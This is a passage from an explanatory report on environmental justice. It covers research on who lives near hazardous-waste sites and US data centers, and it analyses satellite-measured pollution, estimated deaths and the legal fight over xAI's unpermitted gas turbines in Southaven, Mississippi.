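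Been found a different pattern in Houston. The sociologist Robert Bullard had reported in 1983 that 21 of the city's 25 incinerators and landfills stood in mostly Black neighborhoods, although the city was 28% Black. Been dropped old sites with no usable census data and removed Bullard's double counts, which left ten sites. Five of the ten opened in areas with a higher Black share than the city's. Over the following decade the Black share rose around every landfill, and in one neighborhood it more than tripled. By 1990 all the landfill neighborhoods had a higher Black share than Houston as a whole. But Been compared them only with the city average, so she could not separate the effect of a landfill from changes that would have happened anyway.

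National studies soon followed. Mohai and Saha's 2015 review, *Which came first, people or pollution?*, describes two that used the tract method, one by Oakes, Anderton and Anderson (1996) and one by Been and Gupta (1997). Neither found that facilities were placed disproportionately in Black tracts, or that the facilities caused much change in the tracts afterward. Been and Gupta found some tendency for facilities to open in tracts that had a high Hispanic share in 1970, and that tracts with higher poverty were less likely to receive one.

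Pastor, Sadd and Hipp (2001) instead used distance, examining who lived within a quarter mile and within a mile of places in the Los Angeles area that later received hazardous waste facilities. Minority neighborhoods were more likely to receive one, and race predicted this better than income and other economic measures. The researchers found no evidence that minority or poor residents moved toward the facilities afterward. Neighborhoods where one minority group was replacing another, which they called "ethnic churning", also attracted facilities, even if the total minority share stayed the same. A plausible reason is that newcomers have had less time to form the associations that organize opposition.

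Mohai and Saha extended the distance method to the whole country in a 2015 companion study to their review. They drew 3 km circles around 319 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995, grouped the facilities by the five-year period in which they opened, and compared the neighborhoods around each group with the rest of the country in the nearest census. They also followed the neighborhoods through every census from 1970 to 2000. In all six groups, people of color were overrepresented when the facilities opened. The gap then widened, mostly because white residents left while the number of Hispanic and Asian residents rose. The number of Black residents changed little.

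Those trends had usually begun before the facility opened. Mohai and Saha concluded that changing neighborhoods attract facilities, rather than facilities causing the change. The evidence comes from sites that opened after 1975, because the data start in 1970 and show no earlier trend for older sites. A trend that began early could still have slowed if no facility had arrived. Ruling that out would require a comparison with neighborhoods that were changing in the same way but never received a facility. Part of the growth in Hispanic numbers probably came from births, since Hispanic birth rates were higher, but the census counts do not distinguish births from arrivals.

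The sample may also exaggerate the original gap because it contains only facilities that were still operating in 1999. If wealthier neighborhoods were better at getting facilities closed, the sample would be missing facilities they had once hosted.

Other researchers have looked more directly at where people moved. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change*, a chapter in a book on the political economy of environmental justice, followed migration around seven sites in the federal cleanup program from 1970 to 2000 and found little evidence of people moving toward them. Pais and colleagues (2014), whose work is described in Mohai and Saha's review, tracked individual households from 1991 to 2007. White families who moved frequently tended to end up in successively less polluted tracts, and Black families who moved frequently in more polluted ones, even after controls for economic differences.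 The two findings are compatible because families can sort themselves between cleaner and dirtier parts of a city without any noticeable movement toward a particular site.

### Cheap land, weak resistance and discrimination

If companies did build facilities in existing minority neighborhoods, the simplest explanation is cheap land. A company looking for cheap land, good transport and nearby workers may build near poor residents, who are disproportionately people of color, without considering race.

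Companies may also avoid places that are likely to resist, because opposition causes delays and bad publicity. Residents with money, lawyers and political contacts are better at resisting. State officials said they chose Warren County because its land was available, but avoiding resistance explains the choice equally well. Chatham County's land was unavailable only because the local government had refused to sell it.

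Discrimination can be deliberate, but it can also result from past decisions. In the early and middle twentieth century, cities zoned industry into Black neighborhoods, and lenders refused mortgages to Black families who wanted to live elsewhere. A company that now picks land with industrial zoning can end up building beside the families those policies confined there, even without a racial motive.

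James Hamilton, an economist at Duke University, tried to separate these explanations by looking at facilities' plans to expand or shrink. In a 1993 study that Been summarizes, Hamilton compared the plans facilities reported in 1987 with the voter registration, race and income of their counties. Neither race nor income predicted expansion after controls, but facilities in counties with larger minority shares were less likely to plan a reduction. Race and income both predicted where new facilities had opened in the 1970s and early 1980s. Whole counties are a crude unit for this purpose. Hamilton's 1995 study again found no independent effect of race, as Mohai and Saha reported in 2007.

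Mohai and Saha's 2015 study tested the explanations at closer range, using tracts mostly within 3 km of the facilities. If cheap land alone explained the pattern, race should have no effect once the model includes property values, education and occupation.

| Facilities opened | Number | Groups whose larger share predicted a facility, after controls | Did low property values predict one? |
|---|---|---|---|
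| 1966–1970 | 26 | Hispanic | No |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | None | No |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | Black, Hispanic, Asian | No |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | Black, Hispanic | Yes |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | Hispanic, Asian | Yes |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | Asian | Yes |

Mohai and Saha conclude that race predicted the location of facilities better than economic measures did, and that discrimination and weak political power are the best explanations. Their results are less uniform, however. A larger Black share predicted a facility in only two of the six periods, and in the first two periods, areas with a larger Black share were less likely to receive one after controls. The model for those first two periods did not include Asian residents. Cheap land does look insufficient as an explanation, since property values had no effect before 1981. The evidence for resistance is stronger, because areas with more managers and professionals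 were less likely to receive a facility in four of the six periods.

The timing also supports local resistance as an explanation. In an earlier study of Michigan, Saha and Mohai (2005) found no racial or economic gap in where new sites were placed before the 1970s. The gap appeared in that decade and grew in the 1980s, after better-off white communities had learned to fight such projects from disasters such as the buried chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York.

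An effect of race that remains after such controls does not prove that anyone chose a place because of its residents' race. Old zoning maps could produce the same result, as could any other omitted factor that varies with race, such as rail access. Researchers would need records of individual decisions to tell these explanations apart.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Vicki Been argued that if the housing market recreates the pattern, fairer siting would help only temporarily, and governments would also have to enforce laws against housing discrimination. If weak local resistance is the cause, paying communities to accept facilities could make matters worse. The Commission for Racial Justice objected to such payments in 1987 because places with high poverty and unemployment are the least able to refuse them.

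## Neighborhood comparisons: who lives near data centers

In 2025 and 2026, several teams matched American data centers to census data. Most of their figures show existing data centers in places with more people of color than average but no more poverty, and the largest match suggests that planned ones will be in whiter, more sparsely populated places. The teams' conclusions differ more than their figures. One team concluded that data centers are not disproportionately located in poor or non-white communities, while others reported that the neighbors are disproportionately people of color.

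### Past, new and planned sites

That match comes from *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, a working paper by Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) published by UC Berkeley's Energy Institute. They used a list of 5,105 campuses that the data company Aterio compiled from permits, press releases, utility filings and satellite images. They placed each campus in its census tract and looked up the tract's 2020 population. They then grouped the tracts by when a data center opened or is due to open there, and compared each group with all other tracts in the country. Opening dates for planned sites are those announced by March 2026.

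| Average across tracts | Past sites (2010–2023) | New sites (2024–2025) | Planned sites (2026–2030) | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square km | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
| Share in poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Rural share | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |
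| Number of host tracts | 728 | 142 | 705 | |

Tracts with data centers had higher incomes than other tracts in every period, although economists usually expect lower incomes near unpleasant facilities. The $27,000 income gap around new sites is based on only 139 tracts with income data. It may partly reflect Virginia's wealthy northern suburbs, because Virginia was adding around 30 data centers a year at that time, more than any other state.

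The income gap is much smaller for planned sites, at about $6,000, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues suggest that population density explains why. Across American census tracts, income rises as density falls from city to suburb, peaks at around 500 people per square kilometer, and then falls in the countryside. Planned sites average 383 people per square kilometer, on the rural side of that peak. If developers move further into rural areas, the income gap could disappear or reverse.

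The three economists say in their abstract that data centers are not systematically located in communities with a higher non-white share, which plays down their own result for past sites. People of color make up 50% of residents in tracts with older data centers and 42% elsewhere, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The gap for new sites could easily be chance. Neighborhoods with planned sites are slightly whiter than the rest of the country.

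Some of these differences arise because cities are less white than the countryside. If rural residents are about 75% non-Hispanic white and urban residents about 53%, a population that is 23% rural would be 58% white, which matches the average for tracts without data centers. On the same assumptions, the older host tracts, which are only 8% rural, should be 55% white. They are 50% white, so accounting for how rural they are reduces the gap from eight points to five. Planned tracts are 41% rural and should be 62% white, but they are 60%. Planned sites may therefore be in places that are slightly less white than equally rural places elsewhere. However, the calculation treats all rural areas alike, and a two-point difference could reflect which states developers prefer.

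The averages also give every tract the same weight, so a tract expecting twenty data centers counts as much as a tract expecting one. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues report an average of 65 planned openings a month for 2026–2030, which implies around 3,900 data centers in 705 tracts, or more than five per tract on average.

The table uses the 2020 population for every period, so its trend reflects where developers build, not how neighborhoods change. For planned sites, the census came before the data center, which is the right order for judging a siting decision. For a data center that opened in 2011, the census came nine years later, and some residents may have moved in or out because of the data center. Been asked whether landfills or the residents near them came first, and the same question is still open for older data centers.

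A bigger uncertainty is which planned sites companies will build. The announcements add up to 430 GW by the end of 2030, roughly ten times Synergy Research Group's count of the firm American pipeline. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues call their total an outer bound, but they assume that the completed sites will resemble the announced ones. If richer, whiter communities are better at stopping projects, the completed sites will have poorer and less white neighbors than the announcements suggest. The Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026) describes a possible example in Colleton County, South Carolina, where 23% of residents are poor and 41% are Black or Latino. Developers proposed a complex the size of 1,200 football fields there after failing to place a similar one in a whiter, more affluent area.

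### People within a mile of regulated sites

Hampton and Nost (2025) used the distance method in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*. Working with the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research network, they studied 550 data centers that appear in US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records because pollution laws apply to them. They used an archived EPA tool to describe the census block groups (subdivisions of tracts) within one mile of each site. About 4 million people live there.

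They found that these residents were disproportionately people of color compared with the national median, but usually not disproportionately low-income. They gave no percentage for the racial difference, so it can't be compared with the eight-point gap around past sites in the Berkeley paper.

Hampton and Nost mostly analyze air quality. Within the one-mile areas, neighborhoods with larger shares of people of color had more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot. Low-income neighborhoods did not have clearly more pollution on the national scale, but they did have more nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot when ranked within their own states. These results compare neighborhoods that all have a data center nearby, so they are not evidence about where companies choose to build. They also do not show that data centers caused the pollution, since the figures include traffic, factories and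 every other source.

The 550 sites are a selected group. They make up just under 10% of US data centers according to Hampton and Nost, but nearly a fifth of the roughly 3,000 operating sites that Pew counted. The Center for Health Journalism notes that the findings can't be generalized to all data centers. The sites are also mostly urban, with 4 million people living within a mile of them. Each one-mile circle covers about 8.1 square kilometers, so the average density is at least 890 people per square kilometer, and higher if circles overlap. That is well over twice the average density of the tracts where developers plan to build next.

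### Scores compared with what chance would produce

Other studies count the data centers in places that score badly on an official index of environmental and social disadvantage. The count is informative only if readers also know how many places score badly.

The nonprofit Front and Centered used this approach in Washington State in July 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. There is no official list of the state's data centers, so the group compiled its own, with 81 sites. It matched them to a state map that combines environmental risks, such as pesticides and poor water quality, with census information such as race and poverty. Nearly half of the sites were in tracts that scored 7 or above out of 10.

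The map ranks tracts by tenths, as South Seattle Emerald's *Weekend Reads* (2022) explains, so a score of 10 marks the most affected 10% of tracts and scores of 7 to 10 cover about 40%. If developers had scattered 81 data centers at random across the state's tracts, about 32 would have landed in tracts scoring 7 to 10, and the chance of 40 or more landing there would have been about 1 in 20. Real data centers cluster around the same power supplies, which makes a result like this more likely to occur by chance, so the excess is weak evidence of a pattern. Front and Centered also helped develop the map, according to the Washington State Department of Health. The score includes race and poverty, so one cannot tell from a high score which factor is responsible.

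The group also found that over half of the 81 sites were in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of color. This finding could be much stronger than the other, but Inside Climate News does not give the cutoff for "highest." If it means the top fifth of tracts, data centers are heavily concentrated there, but if it means the top half, the result is what chance would produce. Rural also does not necessarily mean white. Cheap hydroelectric power has drawn many data centers to central and eastern Washington, including Grant County, where 45% of residents are Hispanic.

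The national study that used the Environmental Justice Index has the same problem. The federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry's *Technical Documentation for the 2024 Environmental Justice Index* (2024) describes an index built from separate modules, such as environmental burden and health vulnerability. Barrow (2025), in *How the Bipartisan Dirty Data Center Boom is Leaving Taxpayers Without Power*, summarizes the study for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, without naming its authors or giving its sample size. Barrow reports that data centers were not disproportionately in tracts with high overall scores, but that their locations had a "very strong correlation" with social vulnerability, which includes poverty and low education. Barrow's evidence for the correlation is that nearly half of all facilities were in tracts above the national median for social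 vulnerability.

Half of all tracts are above the median by definition, so "nearly half" is what random siting would produce, or slightly less. The study may contain better evidence for the correlation, but this figure doesn't support it. Barrow also reports regional differences that a national average would hide, with clusters in high-scoring places in California, Texas and Illinois and fewer in Virginia.

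Studies of California alone are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Tech Policy Press' *data center boom risks health of already vulnerable communities* compared clusters of data centers with the state's pollution index and found a median score of 7 out of 10. It cautions that this correlation does not show that data centers made anyone ill. Barrow cites the same outlet for the claim that nearly a third of the state's data centers are in its most polluted neighborhoods. The Center for Health Journalism cites a Kapor Foundation report that 82% of them are in areas with poor air quality. Neither article gives the share of all California neighborhoods that fit the same description.

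### Why the results differ

| Study | Data centers | Neighborhood | Compared with | Race | Income or poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues | 5,105 US campuses, past to planned | Host tract | All other US tracts | Less white around past sites, slightly whiter around planned ones | Higher income, equal or lower poverty |
| Hampton and Nost | 550 with EPA records | Within one mile | National and state medians | More people of color | Usually not low-income |
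| Front and Centered | 81 in Washington State | Host tract | State ranking of tracts | Over half in tracts with the highest shares of people of color | Only as part of a combined score |
| Index study, as Barrow describes it | US sites, number not given | Host tract | National median | Not given separately | Nearly half above the median for social vulnerability |

For hazardous waste, Mohai and Saha found a much wider racial gap when they moved from tracts to circles around each site. None of these teams has tried both methods on the same data centers, so the size and direction of the effect here are unknown. The problem is probably worst for planned sites. At 20 people per square kilometer, a tract of 4,000 people covers 200 square kilometers, about 25 times the area of a one-mile circle, and its average income is a poor guide to the incomes of families living next to the site. Aterio's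 data include the latitude and longitude of every campus, so Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues could draw the circles without collecting new data.

The two national datasets also cover different sites. Hampton and Nost's list of facilities with EPA records mostly covers data centers that already operate, while the Berkeley paper includes sites planned through 2030. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict over race. Both teams found more people of color than average near existing sites. Only the areas around planned sites are whiter than the country as a whole, and Hampton and Nost did not study those.

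Even with the same sites and circles, the result would depend on how researchers weight the sites. Suppose ten 20 MW data centers stand in city neighborhoods of 10,000 people each, 45% people of color, and one 1,000 MW campus stands in a rural area with 300 people, 10% people of color. A simple average of the eleven sites is 42% people of color. Weighting by megawatts lowers the average to 16%, because most of the power is at the rural campus, while weighting by number of neighbors raises it to 45%, because almost all the neighbors live in the city.

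None of the studies in the table weights its results by megawatts. In the Berkeley paper, sites that opened between 2010 and 2023 average 21 MW, and those opening from 2024 to 2030 average about 100 MW. Weighting by power would therefore shift the national results toward the tracts with newer sites, which are more rural. But the data include power figures for only about half of the campuses, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues filled the gaps mostly with averages for the same state and year. A weighted comparison would partly reflect those estimates.

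The choice of baseline matters because a few states have so many data centers. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (2026) uses a 2025 industry list of 4,283 sites, a third of which are in Virginia, Texas and California. Texas and California have larger shares of people of color than the country as a whole, so a data center in a typical neighborhood of either state appears to be in an area with a disproportionate share of people of color when compared with the national average. Hampton and Nost found weaker racial differences in air pollution when they used state rankings. A national baseline is appropriate for judging the industry's whole footprint, including which states it prefers, while a state baseline is better for judging how companies choose among neighborhoods within a state.

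A common design would remove the differences in unit, sample and baseline. Researchers could draw circles of the same size around every site on one list and compare them with random points in the same states, with the same mix of urban and rural locations, much as Mohai and Saha did for waste facilities. The shift from cities to the countryside would remain because it is a real change in where companies build. Researchers would also still have to choose whether to count sites, megawatts or people, because each answers a different question.

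### Whether data centers break the usual pattern

Three studies with different designs found no concentration of data centers in poor places, which is fairly strong evidence that data centers differ from waste facilities on income. Two are the tract and one-mile comparisons. The third, in the supplement to *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, is a model of 2,137 counties that controls for power plants, broadband, technology jobs and other factors. In that model, counties had about 9% fewer data centers for each additional standard deviation of poverty.

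The same model showed no link between land prices and the number of data centers, which weakens the explanation that companies are simply looking for cheap land. Generating capacity, broadband quality and technology jobs were much better predictors, and all three are high in prosperous places. The land evidence is inconclusive because the price estimates come from a model calibrated on 2010 data and many data centers occupy leased or converted buildings. According to the supplement, county averages can also hide large differences within a county.

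The racial makeup of neighborhoods around older data centers is more like that around other unwanted facilities. Tracts with these data centers have a larger share of people of color, even after a rough adjustment for being in a city. Their higher incomes and smaller white share may come partly from diverse, well-paid suburbs near technology jobs, where residents differ greatly from people who live near landfills.

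The choice of unit could also be hiding a pattern of poverty, as it did in Mohai and Saha's waste research. The best evidence against this for data centers is that Hampton and Nost used one-mile circles and still found that residents were usually not low-income. However, they note that averaging may have hidden poor communities near individual sites. Their sample is also mostly urban, so it does not rule out poverty close to rural campuses inside large and otherwise comfortable tracts.

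Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues suggest that a community's weakness may now be its local government. Negotiating with a large company takes lawyers, planners and experience, which they argue are probably scarcer in places with fewer people. If they are right, a white, middle-income community could still be badly placed to protect itself, and a comparison of race and income would miss the problem. The injustice would be more procedural than distributive.

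The trend toward rural sites is well documented, but the claim that rural counties lack the capacity to negotiate is conjecture. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues did not measure planning staff, legal budgets or the terms that counties obtained. A test would have to compare small and large counties' agreements for similar projects and include projects that companies withdrew. The Colleton County case suggests that capacity and race can matter together, since the proposal went to its poorer and less white population after a richer place had avoided it.

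### Frontier clusters

None of these studies isolates frontier clusters, so there is no systematic evidence about who lives near them. The average planned site in the Berkeley paper is about a tenth the size of the largest clusters. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied 403 large data centers in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, but they estimated electricity use and carbon emissions and did not examine the neighbors. Half of their sites had a total capacity of 36 MW or less.

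The limited evidence comes mainly from one operator, SpaceX's AI business, which was called xAI when it built its first data center in Memphis. Boxtown, a historic neighborhood a few miles from that site, is 90% Black and has a median household income of $37,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the operator's turbine plant and campuses in South Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, as adjacent to lower-income and historically industrial neighborhoods. The paper also says that the exposure data needed to judge how noise affects different groups do not yet exist. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) relates pollution from the Southaven turbines to race, poverty and income, but only for that location. Memphis is well known because residents and civil rights groups fought the project,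 so it is a poor guide to the average frontier site.

Researchers could match Epoch AI's list of frontier sites to census data, but they would have to change how they measure distance. Meta's Louisiana campus covers nearly twice the area of a circle with a one-mile radius, so a circle that size drawn around the campus's center could lie entirely on company land and contain no residents. Researchers should measure from the property line, or from the turbines if the concern is exhaust.

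The small number of sites is a harder limit. The white share of the population varies widely across planned host tracts, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. With 80 frontier sites and similar variation, researchers could distinguish a racial gap from chance only if it were at least about six points. They would probably detect a gap as large as the one around older data centers, but not one of two or three points.

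## Satellite measurements and health models of air pollution

Memphis is an unusual case, but it is one of the few places where researchers have measured how much pollution an AI data center's own power plant adds to the air. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which harms the lungs of people nearby. Over several hours, nitrogen oxides also react in the air to form ozone and fine particles, which the wind can carry across several states. Satellites can detect nitrogen dioxide, but researchers need a model to estimate deaths from the pollution. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, published in November 2026 by Will Qiang and three colleagues in Hong Kong, uses both.

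### The Colossus sites and their turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its first Colossus data center in 2024 in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis. It ran gas turbines there, at first without air permits. In July 2025 Shelby County's health department issued a permit for 15 turbines on condition that they use selective catalytic reduction (SCR). This equipment adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

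xAI, now part of SpaceX, put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from the computers, which gave a different regulator authority over the exhaust. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI that the turbines would need no permit. The agency called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The machines on the trailers weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about 100 feet long, according to a case summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

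The fleet had 27 turbines by the end of 2025, and its capacity reached roughly 1.5 GW the following May and 1.8 GW two months later. The company promised to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, when a permanent plant of 41 turbines is to replace them, according to a statement reported by the Memphis Flyer. MDEQ approved the permanent plant in March 2026. Its permit requires SCR and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, but neither requirement applies to the temporary fleet next to it. Residents had opposed the permanent plant at a hearing in Southaven in February. The state then held the deciding hearing on an election day, nearly three hours' drive away, according to an NAACP (2026) press release.

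The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in federal court in April 2026. The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of pollution, and the permit requires the best available controls. The NAACP's complaint (2026) covers the first 27 turbines, which could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a case page by the NAACP's lawyers.

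xAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the NAACP had no standing and that it had relied on the state's exemption. In June the Justice Department moved to join the case and end it, as Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported. The Pentagon's chief AI officer supported the motion with a declaration that the company's model had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Mississippi argued that the suit threatened its power to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*.

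On July 30, MDEQ and the operator signed an order agreeing that running the turbines without permits had not violated state rules. The order set a shutdown date for each turbine. It also let 13 turbines run past the exemption's 12-month limit, as News From The States reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

The court rejected these arguments. On October 19 it ruled that the Justice Department could join the case but had no right to end it, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it did have that right, Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI. She held that the plant is not a mobile source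 under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She accepted that the state had fairly told xAI its view, but held that the court was not bound by it. The ruling removes xAI's main defense but does not impose penalties or controls.

### What the satellites recorded

The plant has no continuous monitor for nitrogen oxides, and the nearest official ground monitor for nitrogen dioxide with recent records is about 25 km away. Qiang and colleagues therefore used two satellite instruments. TEMPO stays above North America and scans it every daylight hour. TROPOMI orbits the Earth and passes over a given place about once a day. Researchers can use the amount of sunlight that nitrogen dioxide absorbs to calculate how many molecules of the gas are in the lower atmosphere above each square centimeter of ground.

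A city's column rises and falls with weather and traffic, so one reading near the turbines would prove little. Qiang and colleagues made two subtractions:

local excess = average column within 5 km of the turbines − weighted average column 10 to 20 km away

change = local excess in 2026 − local excess at the same dates and hours in 2024 and 2025

They gave more weight to outer areas that resembled the inner one in land use, traffic and earlier pollution. The first subtraction removes whatever affected the whole region, such as a windy month. The second removes lasting differences between the two areas, such as a busy highway in one.

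From April to July 2026 the local excess rose by 1.10 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66). The average column over the inner area was about 2.2 quadrillion in the two earlier years, so this was an increase of about 49% (interval about 25% to 75%). In August and September, with more turbines on site, the increase was 2.4 times as large.

To find out how unusual this was, Qiang and colleagues used TROPOMI to calculate the same kind of change for 656 urban locations and scored each against its own past variability. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. When they scored every year from 2020 to 2025 the same way, the highest result anywhere was 2.68. Because the score measures how much a place departed from its own history, Southaven is not necessarily the most polluted of the 656, and a large city with heavy traffic every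 year would score near zero.

Several findings point to the turbines as the cause, which the ranking alone cannot establish. The increase was small while the fleet was below 0.7 GW and grew when the fleet did. Across 14 months, each extra 100 MW of turbines without SCR was associated with an increase of 0.16 quadrillion molecules. The added gas lay downwind of the site, fell to half its peak within about 4 km, and was greatest in weak winds, which clear exhaust slowly. Two public power plants in the area would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same effect. Construction dust and trucks are also unlikely causes, since the excess did not rise during construction in the summer of 2025, before any turbines arrived. The same method found no increase around a large data center campus being built in Louisiana.

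These tests make another source very unlikely. They do not show the concentration that people breathe at street level, and the main comparison covers only noon to 4 p.m. The scheduled removal of the turbines offers another test, because the excess should fall clearly once the units without SCR are gone.

### Who lives in the hotspot

Qiang and colleagues defined the hotspot as every area where the increase from April to September was at least 0.5 quadrillion molecules. About 116,000 people live there (uncertainty range 103,000 to 138,000), including 30,000 children. About two-thirds of the residents live in Tennessee.

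| Area | Non-Hispanic Black | Below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 33% | 10% |

On the Tennessee side, 93% of residents are Black. The totals imply a share of roughly 44% on the Mississippi side, still above the average for DeSoto County, where the turbines stand. The state line has the same effect as the tract boundaries in the hazardous waste studies. A researcher who described only the host county would find a mostly non-Black population with little poverty and miss most of the people under the plume. National comparisons, which show that data centers are not usually in poor neighborhoods, would classify Colossus 2 by the tract that holds its computers, wherever its turbines are.

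Tennessee residents could not vote for the officials who exempted the turbines. The exemption also left the turbines out of Mississippi's draft plan for keeping ozone down in DeSoto County, which projects emissions through 2036. MDEQ excluded the temporary turbines from its review of the permanent plant because they did not need a construction permit.

Shelby County had required SCR on the same model of turbine at the first Colossus site. Fourteen of the mobile turbines in Southaven also have SCR, including seven of the first eight to arrive, so the equipment works on trailer-mounted turbines. The operator was not required to install it on the rest.

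### From exhaust to deaths

A health model estimates deaths from emissions in steps, each of which adds uncertainty. The first step is an inventory of what the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues listed every unit and multiplied the emission rate for each turbine model by the time the unit had probably run, based on the operator's hours for June 2026. They estimated average emissions of 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 1,900 metric tons a year. Earthjustice's figure of more than 5,000 tons does not conflict with this estimate because it is for what the fleet is able to emit. Estimates from gas delivery records, 181 to 309 kg an hour for late summer, are consistent with the inventory.

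In the second step, a computer model called InMAP simulates how nitrogen oxides drift and turn into particulate nitrate, a kind of fine particle, and estimates the added concentration in each area.

The third step applies a result from long-term studies that compare death rates among large groups of adults in cleaner and dirtier places. Suppose such a study finds 6% more deaths for every 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air. If a power plant adds 0.1 micrograms per cubic meter to the air over a million people, of whom 9,000 would otherwise die each year, the model predicts about five extra deaths a year, though nobody can identify the people who died because of the plant.

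Economists then attach a dollar value to each death, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $110 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11 million to prevent one expected death. Qiang and colleagues used roughly this value.

The main estimate, from the InMAP model, is 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at about $49 million. A second model, AP4, gave 6.0 when it treated the exhaust as released at ground level. Using a more recent health study raised InMAP's estimate to 8.5, so the choice of health study matters more than the choice between these two models. All these estimates leave out particles emitted directly by the turbines, asthma from nitrogen dioxide and the effects of ozone. The true number of deaths is therefore probably higher than 4.4, although both models simplify the chemistry and could be wrong in either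 direction.

Tennessee has 35% of the estimated deaths, Mississippi 18% and other states 47%, so about 82% occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorized the fleet. Half occur within about 150 km. People in the hotspot breathe most of the extra nitrogen dioxide, but most of the estimated deaths from particles are among people who live beyond it. No hearing in Southaven or Memphis would represent those people, and their individual risk is so small that they have little reason to attend one.

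### Why SCR pays over 30 years but not over one stay

Turbines without SCR produced about 78% of the fleet's electricity and about 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting SCR to all of them would prevent about 88% of the deaths. Running the cleanest units first would prevent 20 to 34% of the deaths without new equipment.

Whether SCR is worth its cost depends on how many years of use are counted, because the owner pays most of the cost at the start and the health benefit builds up slowly. Suppose SCR on a new turbine costs $100 to install and $5 a year to run, and prevents $20 of health damage a year. Economists value a future benefit less than an immediate one, so they discount later years, here by 7% a year.

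| Years counted | Damage prevented | Total cost | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19 | $105 | 0.18 |
| 2 | $36 | $109 | 0.33 |
| 10 | $140 | $135 | 1.04 |
| 30 | $248 | $162 | 1.53 |

These dollar amounts are invented, but they match the study's benefit-to-cost ratios: about 0.18 over one year, 0.33 to 0.34 over two, and 1.49 to 1.62 over 30, with costs recovered after nine or ten years. If Mississippi counted only the 18% of the damage that falls on its own residents, the turbine in this example would return $0.28 per dollar even over 30 years, compared with $0.27 to $0.29 in the study.

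A regulator who considers each temporary stay separately will therefore reject SCR at every site the turbine visits, even though SCR would have prevented damage worth more than its cost over the turbine's working life. Retrofitting the turbines already in Southaven looks even worse, because it would prevent damage worth less than 8% of its cost in the time they have left there.

The 30-year view is justified only if the turbines move to other sites and keep running. The company that leases out this fleet spreads the cost of its turbines over 25 years, and one of its contracts with another data center could last 18 years. South Australia installed nine emergency turbines in 2017, and by 2022 private operators had moved them to two other power stations, where they run under 25-year leases. The return on SCR would be lower if a turbine moved to a remote desert, where it would harm fewer people,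 or if it ran fewer hours. With a 3% discount rate, the 30-year ratio rises above 2.

Federal and state rules link selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions, to how long a turbine stays on site. Federal standards let new temporary gas turbines, which can stay for up to 24 months, emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, compared with the permanent plant's limit of 2. Mississippi's order gave the turbines with SCR extra time because they are cleaner, but only until the end of 2026. In September the state moved the deadlines for most of the dirtier turbines to between March and July 2027. On that schedule, the average emission rate of the authorized turbines will rise by about 16% in January 2027, after the cleaner units' deadline passes.

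Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it is moved, so that the buyer would install SCR before the turbine first ran. Installing SCR then also costs about 20% less capital than adding it later. The standards would be the same on both sides of a state line. In October 2026, a proposed federal rule for turbines of this kind went to the White House for review.

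### National estimates for grid power

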